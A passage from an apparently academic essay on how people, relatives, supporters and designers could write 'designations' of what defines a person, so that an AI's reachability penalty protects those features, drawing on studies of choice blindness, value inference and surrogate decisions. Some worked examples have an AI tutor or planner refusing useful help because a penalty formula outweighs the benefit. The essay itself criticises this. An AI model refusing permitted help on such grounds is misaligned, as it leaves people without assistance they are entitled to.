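The study mostly compared the forecasts of people of one age with the memories of people ten years older, so it didn't follow individuals to measure how much they changed. The gap could arise because people underestimate how much they will change or because they exaggerate how much they have changed. Either way, someone's confidence that she will always care about something is weak evidence that she will, which strengthens the case for reviewing designations.

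### Answers that change between sessions

Keswani and colleagues mainly wanted to know how often people changed their answers. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the facts reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. The sessions were about two days apart on average.

When people saw the same pair of patients repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The maximum possible was 50%, which would mean choosing each patient equally often. Answers were more consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient than when the facts were evenly divided. Carelessness is unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency, because the researchers had excluded sessions in which people failed an attention check.

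The way people decided also changed over time. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices in each session, and the models for two sessions tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some people increasingly relied on a single fact. They may have been working out what they thought, or getting tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which, and that an AI should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second.

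The participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients, and a person's religion is presumably steadier than her answers to a series of kidney dilemmas. The weights people give the features they designate may vary more than their choice of features. Suppose the weight Ben gives his musical taste varies between 0.5 and 0.7 from day to day. The penalty for the tutor's study plan then varies between 0.30 and 0.42. The plan is worth only 0.25, so the tutor always rejects it.

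His classmate Lena is considering the same course, with the same expected effects. The weight she gives her musical taste varies between 0.35 and 0.55, so her penalty varies between 0.21 and 0.33, and whether she can take the course depends on the day she filled in the form. Averaging several answers would help. But a mistake would also do the least harm in her case, because by her own standards the benefit of the course is about equal to the loss it might cause.

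### Defending an answer one never gave

Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in Sweden to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements, for example that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale. The survey was rigged so that when participants turned the page, a strip of paper came away and two of the statements now had the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had opposed surveillance now appeared to support it.

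The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent failed to notice at least one of the two reversals, and many of them argued fluently for the view they had rejected a few minutes earlier.

Perhaps they had never cared much about those statements, most of which concerned public policy or abstract principles. A nun would surely notice if a form recorded her as an atheist. But a designation form with thirty boxes would also collect many answers that people hold as weakly as a view on email surveillance, and someone reading the form couldn't tell these from answers that matter as much as the nun's vocation.

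This also affects how to check a designation. If a company shows Ana her list and asks whether it is correct, her agreement proves little, even if she gives good reasons, because Hall and colleagues' participants accepted and defended answers they hadn't given. Asking her to write the list again without seeing the first one would be a better test.

Adding a false item to Ana's list to see whether she notices would be riskier, because it could give her a commitment she never had. Strandberg, Hall and others reported in 2018 that people given false feedback about their political attitudes still leaned towards the false answers a week later.

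### What an AI concluded from a month of chats

An AI could draft the list instead. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people exchange messages with a chatbot called Day for about a month. Day's instructions were to chat like a good friend and did not mention values. Participants also completed a standard 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values, rating each item from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). A language model then answered the same questionnaire for each person, using only their chats.

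The model's answer matched the person's 30.1% of the time and was within one point 63.6% of the time. The overall correlation between their scores was about 0.58. The 63.6% figure is less impressive than it looks, because two sets of random answers on a six-point scale would fall within one point of each other 44% of the time, and more often if both favoured the same end.

Yun and colleagues also calculated weighted kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and counts large misses more heavily. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

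| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Wealth | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Security of society | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Freedom of thought | 74.6% | 0.01 |

Freedom of thought has one of the highest figures in the middle column and the lowest kappa. This is probably because nearly everybody rated it highly and the model did too, so the model's ratings were usually close but didn't reflect differences between people. A designation depends on those differences, so kappa is more useful here.

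The model tended to overstate how much people valued independence and understate how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues think it probably learned this bias from its training data. Tradition in this questionnaire includes respect for religious customs, so a model with this bias would be likely to give too little weight to Ana's faith and too much to her wish to think for herself.

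The model also assumed that people didn't care about things they hadn't mentioned. One man rated a secure and stable society at 5, but the model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. It took another man's cheap kebab as evidence that he didn't care about wealth. A third was surprised that the model hadn't inferred from his talk of meditation that he cared about nature. One woman observed that if she kept telling someone about her job, they would form their whole impression of her from it.

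Participants first compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own answers and one on the model's. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the chart based on their own answers. After reading the model's reasons, some participants changed their minds about themselves.

The man who had rated a secure society at 5 read the model's statement that he never really thought about it. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, or deferring to a machine more than its evidence warrants. He also came to think his chats showed a wish to be rich that he had been talking himself out of. A woman who had rated caring for nature at 5 accepted the model's rating of 2 as fair, because she did little about it. Others realised they had misread the questions.

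Some of these revisions seem better justified than others. Someone who misread a question can read it again, and the woman could compare the model's claim with what she did for nature. The man had only a fluent explanation to check, and it was based on a subject he hadn't discussed. If an AI drafts a designation, it should probably have to cite something the person did or said, and never treat their silence about a feature as evidence against it.

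Another part of the study suggests how an AI could help people who know what matters to them but can't put it into words. For each participant, an AI answered five questions, three of which the participant had supplied, such as what love meant to them. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 to 6, without knowing how the AI had produced it. On the questions they had supplied, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83 and answers based only on their 19 questionnaire scores averaged 4.62, so people often recognised themselves in answers they hadn't written.

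However, recognition is a lenient test. Answers based on random values still averaged 3.70, partly because they were pleasant and vague, while answers based on values opposite to the person's own averaged 2.27. So an AI that offers Ana a description of her faith should offer several, including some written for other people, and keep one only if she clearly prefers it to the rest.

The participants were in their twenties, and the researchers found them through their own contacts. Many were moving country or starting a degree or career, so their sense of themselves may have been unusually open to change. People in that position are also likely to ask an AI for advice about their lives.

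### Values in how a person divides possibilities

Some of what a person values may be missing from any list of values. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz imagines Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. She no longer believes the dietary laws matter, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she still counts days from sunset. If an AI asked Masha what defines her, she would describe a secular life.

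Aronowitz argues that Masha still values something of her old life, because the way she divides her options affects what she does. If she asked "spicy or not?" instead, she might eat a different dinner. Such a division is a state abstraction that Masha uses to plan her life.

Aronowitz argues that such divisions have sources other than a person's values. In contrast, an engineer who builds a robot to escape from mazes first decides what to reward and then gives it a map that suits the task, so the map adds nothing to what the robot is for. In one experiment, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which matches how the two languages use verbs. Old divisions can also survive in memory because replacing them takes effort.

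This evidence shows that people don't derive all their divisions from their current values, but not that a leftover division is itself a value. Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether past values survive as leftover divisions, and Masha might say that "meat or dairy?" is only a habit. Aronowitz considers Masha ambivalent. Masha could resolve this by dropping the division or by taking up some of her old values again.

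The division between meat and dairy matters for reachability even if it is only a habit. Suppose a meal-planning AI always asks Masha whether she wants something quick or something slow, and after a year she no longer thinks in terms of meat and dairy. She designated nothing religious, so the AI incurs no penalty. But if she ever wants to return to religious life, she will have lost a part of it that she had kept after she stopped believing.

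A list can also include a value without protecting it. In Aronowitz's example, Hamza cares about birds and always picks the option he thinks is best for them. But when he buys windows, he sorts them into single-pane and double-pane, even though he knows that a visible coating does far more to keep birds safe. An AI shopping assistant could make his concern for birds ineffective without changing it, by choosing which categories to show him.

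### Asking about real choices

People may do better if an interviewer asks about choices they have made instead of their values in the abstract. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) presents a method for this. It follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects something she values.

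In this method, a chatbot asks a person about a choice that mattered to them and what they paid attention to while making it. It sets aside whatever was only a means to an end and writes the rest on a "values card" with a title and a short summary. This separates values that share a name. For example, honesty may involve noticing how strong the evidence for a claim is for one person, and noticing whether the words feel true to who they are for another.

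Ana's designation needs this sort of detail because "my faith" alone is too vague to measure. An interviewer might ask about the Sunday before an exam when she went to church anyway. If she remembers looking forward to an hour in which she planned nothing, and to people who would have noticed her absence, the AI has something definite to keep reachable. Joining a choir might give her other people who would notice her absence, but it probably wouldn't replace the hour without planning.

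Questions about attention could also reveal some of what a list would miss. Masha might well mention meat and dairy if asked how she chose her lunch. Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that people find it harder to claim a value they have never practised, because they wouldn't know what to pay attention to. If someone answers with a slogan about abortion, the chatbot asks about one of their own choices, which usually produces a more personal answer.

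A representative sample of 500 Americans tried the method on three deliberately divisive questions, including a request for advice about abortion. Participants overwhelmingly endorsed their cards and said they came away with a better idea of what was important to them, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process.

These results are encouraging, but they are mainly evidence that people liked the process and its output. Hall and colleagues' participants also stood by answers they hadn't given. A person who leaves with a clearer idea of what matters to her may have discovered it or created it with the chatbot. Stuart Armstrong's case for short questions applies to this interview too.

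Klingefjord and colleagues also use the method for a different purpose, to combine many people's values into a shared guide for AI behaviour. After the interviews, they ask participants which of two values is wiser in a given situation. They count one value as wiser than another for someone if she no longer needs the second once she has learned to choose by the first. Most participants (89%) thought the combined result was fair even if their own value didn't come out on top. The interview is useful for a designation without this comparison, which would be a mistake to include because it encourages people to outgrow the values they came to protect.

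### A short list with rough weights

Most adults can probably supply a usable designation if they only have to name a few features and say roughly how much each one matters. The evidence gives little support for precise weights, and the examples of Ana and Ben suggest that precision often makes no difference. If Ana and Ben had each named two features and the tutor had given each feature a weight of 0.5, Ana's penalty would have been 0.15 and Ben's 0.30. With the study plan worth 0.25, the tutor would have made the same decisions as under their exact weights.

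Three levels would add a little detail. A feature could be one the person must be able to get back, one they would miss, or one they don't mind losing. The levels might count for 3, 1 and 0 before rescaling. If Ana and Ben each put their memory in the middle level and their other feature at the top, the top feature gets a weight of 0.75. The penalties are about 0.23 and 0.45, and the decisions again stay the same.

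The order of the questions matters too. Yun and colleagues suggest that an AI could have people say what they think before it gives its own view. Ana would therefore write her own list first. An interviewer with no stake in the answers would then ask about some choices from different parts of her life. She would consider suggestions from an AI or reminders about moral traits only after that. The AI could propose additions, with evidence from things she had said or done, but it couldn't propose removing anything on the grounds that she never mentions it.

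A few weeks later she would repeat the exercise without looking at her first list. Features on both lists would get their full weight. A feature on only one list would get a lower weight until the next review, because she may have made it up that day or forgotten it the other time. Anything she never listed, including the way she sorts her options, would have only the small default weight the designers had set.

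No published study appears to have tested this procedure, and it would not suit everyone. Someone might produce two lists with nothing in common. He may have no particular feature that defines him, so a designation would protect little. Or he may have commitments as deep as Ana's but be bad at listing them. An interviewer could ask him about more choices, but if his answers kept changing, the AI would have to rely on the default weights.

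## People who cannot state a choice at all

An adult who is bad at listing what defines him can still object to a list someone else has written. A baby or a woman in the last stage of Alzheimer's disease can't. The two have little else in common, so the same substitute for a stated choice won't suit both.

A baby hasn't yet formed the commitments and memories that such a choice would cover. An adult with a severe intellectual disability may have been attached to the same person, song or weekly swim for decades without having words for these attachments. People with advanced dementia or lasting unconsciousness once had such mental features and could describe them, and they may have left evidence of what they would have chosen.

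Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, also distinguish children who will one day be able to decide for themselves from those who never will. A healthy baby may grow up and tell her parents they guessed wrong, but if a child will never be able to decide, nobody can check a guess about what she would have decided.

For someone who is permanently unconscious, the penalty is 0 no matter what is on the list, as it was for Margo's lost outlook, so relatives and doctors have to decide about treatment on other grounds.

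For the others, the score has to include help from carers as well as friends. Otherwise a man who can't leave the house alone would already score close to 0 for his love of swimming, and an AI could cut him off from it with little penalty.

### Asking relatives

When patients can't decide about their treatment, many legal systems ask a relative to choose what the patient would have chosen, which is called substituted judgement. Relatives could fill in a designation in the same way.

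*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of how well people predict a patient's treatment choices. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their relatives or chosen representatives predicted their answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 paired answers, the predictions were right 68% of the time. Representatives whom patients had picked themselves were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

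Random guesses on a yes-or-no question would be right about half the time. If 68% of patients refused a treatment, a stranger who always guessed "refuse" would match the relatives' 68%. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that more than 90% of the situations involved treatment needed to save or sustain life, so the figure may not apply to questions about faith or music. Nobody appears to have measured how well relatives can name the features a person would have chosen.

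Later work suggests why relatives predict wrongly. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants expected their partner to decide much as they would. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not fully set aside their own. Earlier conversations with their partner gave them confidence. *I Wish I Knew* describes research in which such conversations made people less likely to answer "don't know" but did not clearly make them more accurate.

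When a relative writes the list, the penalty partly reflects the relative's own priorities. Suppose Ana never made a designation and is recovering from a brain injury. An AI proposes a rehabilitation plan that is worth 0.25 but would lower the reachability of her religious commitment by 0.5. Ana would have given her faith a weight of 0.6, making the penalty 0.30, so the AI would reject the plan. Her brother, who has never understood why she goes to church, gives it a weight of only 0.2. That reduces the penalty to 0.10, and the plan goes ahead.

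### What families think is essential

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) provide some evidence about what relatives would put on such a list. They recruited 248 people, mostly women describing a husband or partner, from online support groups for families of patients with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages empathy and honesty, whereas Alzheimer's disease is better known for damaging memory. The third disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), mainly affects movement, so it served as a comparison.

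Each relative rated how much the patient had changed on a range of traits and answered four questions about identity, including whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. Patients with ALS averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how far they were still "the same person underneath", compared with 3.4 for those with Alzheimer's and 3.0 for those with frontotemporal dementia. The diseases interfered with daily life to about the same extent, so severity alone doesn't explain the difference.

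Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how much each kind of change contributed to perceived loss of identity. Moral change had a standardised coefficient of 0.73, meaning that an increase of one standard deviation in moral change was associated with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived loss of identity. Loss of language had a coefficient of 0.15. Memory loss, depression and changes in traits such as creativity and humour had no measurable effect.

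The result for memory is uncertain. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the coefficient for memory loss was 0.28, more than half the coefficient for moral change. It was not statistically significant, but with only 114 patients the study could easily have missed a real effect. Each patient's ratings also all came from one relative, and a relative who felt the patient had become a stranger may have rated him harshly on everything.

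If relatives wrote designations on this basis, they would give most of the weight to a man's kindness and might give none to his memory of his mother's voice, though he might have preferred the reverse. Strohminger and Nichols think moral traits may matter less when people judge their own identity. They also found that relationships suffered most when patients changed morally, and that the feeling of having lost the person accounted for this. A wife who puts her husband's warmth at the top of his list may be protecting something he valued, something she misses, or both.

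Asking her different questions would probably help. She knows that he rang his brother every Sunday and kept his mother's letters by the bed, though she may not know what made him himself.

### Prediction by machine

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor, in 2014. A large survey would record people's age, religion and other characteristics alongside the treatments they say they would want. An algorithm would then estimate a patient's wishes from the answers of similar people. Critics objected that this replaces a patient's own reasons with the habits of her demographic group.

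*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tries to meet the objection by proposing to train a language model further on material by or about one patient, such as emails, medical records and choices in games designed to reveal trade-offs. The model would predict which treatments she would want, how strongly, and how she would like others to decide for her, including how much say her family should have. Its output would have much the same form as a designation, with features, weights and some meta-preferences.

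Some critics doubt that emails and social media posts reveal what people value, since people show others a flattering version of themselves. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that people also do this when they fill in formal care plans, and they would let each person exclude sources in advance. Other critics hold that respecting someone means understanding her reasons, and that a model can't do this. Earp and colleagues answer that knowing whether a patient wants a treatment is still useful, even if nobody understands exactly why. A model could also cite its evidence, such as an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live unable to talk to his family.

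For a designation, a more worrying objection is that the model may fall back on the most common view in its original training data, which would harm unusual people most. Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem that only experiments can settle. In the chatbot study by Yun and colleagues, a model made an error of this general kind by understating how much people cared about tradition.

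Experiments so far leave the question open. Earp and colleagues had not finished a detailed prototype by April 2026. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) is the closest test, and two critics of the proposal, Starke and Jox, worked on it. The study used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, and all three models, including one that used only demographic data, were more accurate than the participants' own partners. This is encouraging for a single medical question with two answers, but a list of what defines someone has no fixed set of answers to predict from.

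Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports a similar figure for GPT-4, which predicted about 70% of choices between treatments. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers per patient to 64% with ten, then levelled off. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, by Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir, appears to describe the same project, and its 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real people's choices about cancer care. Designations exist because people's preferences differ, but a later abstract, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, says that the 70% figure came from data in which patients had similar preferences, and that it was still unclear whether a model could capture the differences between them.

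Even a good score would only show that a model can predict healthy people's answers to hypothetical questions. A patient who recovers may give a different answer because the illness changed her, and a patient who never recovers can't be asked.

Someone in the early stages of dementia could train the predictor while she can still correct it. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people trained a prototype to make care decisions for them across five scenarios, and nine revised at least one preference while doing so. One participant said that the scenarios, unlike a multiple-choice form, revealed how "minute nuances" could change a choice. The nine may have revised their preferences because they discovered what they wanted or because the prototype influenced them.

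When a predictor is used, the judgement in the penalty comes partly from the patient's past self, partly from the strangers in the training data and partly from the developers who decided which sources counted. Wilkinson and colleagues think a predictor is inappropriate for children who will never be able to make their own decisions. Such a child has no record of considered choices to learn from, and no adult who can make decisions was ever in the child's position. Wilkinson and colleagues would instead rely on the child's best interests, giving some weight to what the child wants now.

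### Supported decision-making

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives more weight to what a person wants now. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires governments to provide the support they need to use it. The committee that monitors the convention went further in its *General Comment No. 1* (2014). It told governments to adopt supported decision-making in place of guardianship and other arrangements in which someone else decides for the person. If supporters can't establish what someone wants after serious efforts, the committee said, they should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not on their own view of the person's best interests. Some governments disagree, including Canada and Australia, which have declared that they take the convention to allow substitute decisions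 in some circumstances.

Take Joe, who is 40, has a severe intellectual disability and doesn't speak. He swims every Thursday with a carer called Martin. When somebody picks up the swimming bag, he goes to the front door. An AI that plans his week proposes a cheaper art class for Thursday afternoons. Joe's sister and his carers think he has a settled attachment, but they don't know to what. So they try a different pool, then a different carer, then a walk with Martin. Joe is content at the new pool and on the walk, but sits on the floor and won't move when Martin isn't there. His supporters put Martin on the list and leave off swimming.

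Michael Cohen's proposed AI also got its list of features from observed behaviour. But in Joe's case, people who know him test their interpretation with him, and he can reject it by sitting on the floor.

The penalty reflects Joe's judgement as his supporters understand it, and they may mistake their own wishes for his when they interpret his reactions. This happened with facilitated communication. In the early 1990s, many families and professionals believed that non-speaking autistic people could type messages if a facilitator steadied their hand. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues (1993) tested this by showing the typist and the facilitator different pictures. The typed answers never correctly named the typist's picture, and some named the facilitator's. The facilitators had sincerely believed that the words weren't theirs.

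An AI that translated Joe's gestures into sentences could repeat the mistake on a larger scale, and its sentences would sound more certain than his gestures are. His sister and Martin could separately write down what they think matters to Joe, and the AI could give full weight only to what both had listed. Someone other than Martin would have to decide whether Martin belongs on the list.

### An open future

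A baby's reactions show hunger and comfort, but very little about which commitments she will want to be able to return to in thirty years. Predicting her future wishes is also risky, because whoever raises her helps form them. Wilkinson and colleagues call preferences self-reinforcing if making a choice for someone makes her more likely to approve of it later. An AI could fill a girl's childhood with either chess or prayer and correctly predict that she would be glad of it.

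The philosopher Joel Feinberg offered a way to protect children without predicting what they will want. *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) describes rights that adults hold in trust for a child until she can use them. A baby can't yet walk down the street, but anyone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to do so. Feinberg applied the idea to a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. He worried that an education fit only for Amish life would decide the children's future before they could decide it themselves.

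The designers of a reachability penalty could set a broad default that protects the same features for every young child, such as literacy, curiosity and the ability to form close attachments. The penalty would then depend on the designers' judgement. They might overlook features that their own culture takes for granted, and they might also protect too much.

Children lose some abilities as they grow up. Werker and Tees (1984) found that babies from English-speaking families could tell apart Hindi consonants that sound identical to most English-speaking adults, but had largely lost this ability by their first birthday. The loss seems to be part of learning a language. Kuhl, Conboy and colleagues (2005) found that babies who were better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language at about seven months tended to be worse at distinguishing foreign ones, and their language developed faster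 over the next two years.

Suppose a default protects a baby's ability to learn each of 20 languages as a native speaker, with a weight of 0.05 for each. Her father, who speaks Polish, is shy and rarely talks to her, so he asks an AI to coach him to talk to her more. Without coaching, every language scores 0.7. With it, Polish rises to 1 and the other 19 fall to 0.4. The penalty for those drops is 19 × 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.285. If the coaching is worth only 0.25, the AI refuses to help him because the penalty is larger.

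The formula ignores the improvement in her Polish because it counts gains as zero. That rule does little harm to an adult who wants to keep what she already has, but a baby has nearly everything still to gain. Letting the gain offset the losses would reduce the penalty only to 0.27. A coarser state abstraction works better. If the default protects only the ability to speak at least one language fluently, the coaching improves that ability and the penalty is zero.

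A default can also be too coarse. If it protects only "some language", it doesn't require an AI that talks to a girl in English all day to keep Polish reachable, even if her grandparents speak only Polish. The same problem arises with "some close attachment" and "some set of values". Claudia Mills argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future?* (2003) that parents can't keep every future open and shouldn't try, because a child who samples everything may never get to know anything well. The girl's parents have to choose some attachments for her, and a default can at most stop an AI from making that choice in a way she can't later undo.

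### Who writes the list

| Person | Who writes the list | Who or what can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Infant | Designers, with additions from parents | The child, as she grows up |
| Adult with a severe intellectual disability | People who know him, independently of one another | His reactions |
| Adult with advanced dementia | The patient, if she left a designation; otherwise relatives, with a predictor as a check | Her records and her present reactions |
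| Permanently unconscious adult | Nobody, since every penalty is zero | Nothing |

Infants cannot choose yet, so for them the proposal does become a list set by other people. Calling the designers' default list a designation would hide who made it. The right to an open future provides a reason for having a default and a date for handing the list over to the child, but someone still has to decide what goes on the list.

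The proposal still serves some of its purpose in Joe's case. Other people write his list, but it includes Martin, whom a common list would never have included, and Joe can get an entry changed by how he behaves. Given the aim of a designation, his supporters also have to ask what Joe would want to be able to get back, rather than what a good life for a disabled man contains. They may answer badly, and if Joe's reactions are too faint to read, their answer will be little more than their own opinion.

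A woman with dementia may have left a designation, and her relatives should not be able to replace it with their own priorities. But the designation may not cover everything that matters to her now. If she has come to love a doll she would once have found embarrassing, her carers could add the doll to her list without removing anything. The AI would then apply both the old list and the new one, as it would during a waiting period.

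Children could take over their lists in the same way. A seven-year-old could add her grandmother's Polish songs to the default, but she couldn't remove literacy. Additions carry little risk because they only give the AI more to keep reachable. Removals could wait until she is old enough to make other lasting decisions.

No single age suits every decision. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah, a 12-year-old who refused a heart transplant, whose story is based on a British case from 2008. Several people who talked to her thought she understood the choice. She later changed her mind, had the operation, and at 18 said she was glad. A reachability penalty would have counted heavily against her refusal, since death puts every feature out of reach. But Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that letting her refuse may have given her room to change her mind, and that forcing the operation on her might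 have hardened her opposition.
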